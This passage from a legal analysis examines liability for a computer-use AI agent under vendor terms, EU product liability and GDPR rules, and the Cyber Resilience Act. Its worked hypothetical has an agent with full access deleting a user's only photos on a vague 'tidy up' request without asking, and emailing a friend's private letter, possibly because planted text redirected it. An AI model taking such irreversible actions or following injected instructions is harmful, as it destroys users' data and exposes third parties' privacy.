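Many vendors try to limit their liability in their terms of use. OpenAI's general terms from December 2024 cap it at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's consumer terms from 2025 also have a $100 minimum but count only six months of payments. A user with a $20 monthly subscription could claim at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. OpenClaw uses the widely used MIT licence, which provides the software "as is" and "without warranty of any kind".

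American courts often enforce caps like these for financial losses, though state laws vary. In the EU, a vendor can't use a cap against a person who claims under the product liability directive, and national laws can't set a financial ceiling on those claims either. For losses the directive doesn't cover, such as the loss of a professor's notes, a cap may still be valid if it satisfies national contract law and the EU's rules on unfair terms.

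### How far EU countries have got

The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Germany's law passed parliament on 8 October and was published on 27 October. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that five days before the deadline Austria had only a ministry's draft and no government bill in parliament. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* says that Lithuania and Croatia adopted laws in June and July, and LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), updated in August 2026, also lists Hungary. In September, seven countries, including France, Ireland and Austria, had not published a draft, according to Drug & Device Law (2026). Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, as CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes.

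Someone who loses photos in a country that has missed the deadline generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Courts there should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the person might have a claim against the state for the delay.

EU countries are supposed to adopt the same level of protection, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that their draft laws already differed over undiscoverable defects, the disclosure of evidence, and compensation for non-material harm such as distress. The last difference matters most for lost family photos, which may be priceless to their owner but have no market value. Where the law compensates only financial loss, the owner may receive little beyond the cost of trying to recover them.

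### Personal data and consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a letter from the user's friend if someone other than the user is legally responsible for processing it. The GDPR exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, but it applies to controllers, the people or organizations that decide why and how to process data. A vendor that receives the letter on its servers may be a controller, depending on what it does with the letter. A developer whose program runs entirely on the user's machine may never process the letter.

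Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Clicking Allow on a Mac only lets a program open certain files, so it isn't necessarily consent in this legal sense. A vendor can also process data on other grounds, such as needing the data to provide a service the user ordered. If the files include a letter from a friend, the user's click or order doesn't give the friend's consent, so the vendor needs some other justification for processing the letter. It would probably argue that it has a legitimate interest in helping people manage their mail, which a court would weigh against the friend's privacy.

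Article 25 is the closest that European data protection law comes to least privilege. By default, a controller may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. An agent sorting invoices would not need to send private letters to its vendor's servers. However, a vendor might define the purpose as helping with anything on the computer, which would make nearly all data seem necessary. Regulators could insist on a narrower purpose for each task, but how they will apply Article 25 to general-purpose agents is unsettled.

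### Security by default

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply most connected products, including computer programs, with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Nonprofits that support open-source projects have lighter duties.

An agent that runs outside its sandbox by default, with access to every file, might not meet this requirement. Vendors will argue that default settings must also let the product work. Regulators will have to decide how much access an agent needs when it is first installed, possibly before the user has given it a task.

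Some of the Act's duties already apply. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). It isn't clear how this applies to prompt injection. A vendor could treat each successful attack as exploiting a vulnerability in its agent, or regard prompt injection as a general limitation of language models that it doesn't have to report.

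The Act could also help users who sue. If an agent violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the user suffered, a court applying the product liability directive must presume that the agent is defective. From the end of 2027, a user harmed by an insecure default could therefore avoid having to prove the defect, which is the hardest part of the case.

### The photos and the letter

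The new product liability law would apply if the user whose agent deleted the photos and emailed the letter lived in Germany and had paid for the agent, and if its vendor had first supplied it there on 15 December 2026.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The user, over the advertisement | "Safe" was misleading and led to the purchase or the grant, which led to the loss | How safe an agent must be, and whether a grant is a transactional decision |
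| The user, over the deleted photos | The agent was defective, and the defect destroyed private data | Whether misreading a vague request is a defect |
| The friend, over the letter | The vendor was responsible for the processing and broke the GDPR, which caused harm | Who is the controller when an agent sends an email by mistake |

A record of the agent's commands would be the best evidence that it deleted the photos. The user would call the deletion an obvious malfunction, while the vendor would say that "tidy up" can include deleting things. The user has the better argument if the photos were the only copies and the agent deleted them without asking, since hardly anyone who asks for a tidy folder expects to lose photos permanently. The vendor would then argue that the user was careless to grant full access, which would be difficult if the vendor had told people that the agent was safe.

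Even a successful claim could be worth very little. The user could recover the cost of restoring the photos, but German law generally limits compensation for non-material harm to injuries to a person's body, health, freedom or sexual self-determination. The user may therefore receive less if the photos can't be restored, even though the loss is greater. The same limit applies to the claim over the advertisement, and the user would also have to show that they saw the advertisement and relied on it.

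The friend may be in a better position, because the GDPR allows compensation for non-material harm. They would have to show that the vendor broke a specific duty, such as the duty to keep data secure, which a leak alone doesn't prove. They would also need to show actual harm, though the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. If planted text caused the agent to send the letter, the friend could argue that the vendor's safeguards were inadequate against a known kind of attack. If the agent picked the wrong address, the vendor would say that it was carrying out the user's instructions and that sending the email was the user's private activity.

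In the United States, the user would probably start with a state consumer protection claim over the word "safe", and would have to deal with the liability cap in the vendor's terms. A product liability claim would also be possible, but the user would first have to persuade a court that the agent was a product and the photos were property. The FTC could act against the advertisement without proving that anyone lost a file, though an order like Zoom's would bring the user no money. The friend would have the hardest case, because the usual American privacy claim for revealing private facts requires that the facts reach the public or a large number of people, and the agent sent the letter to one stranger.
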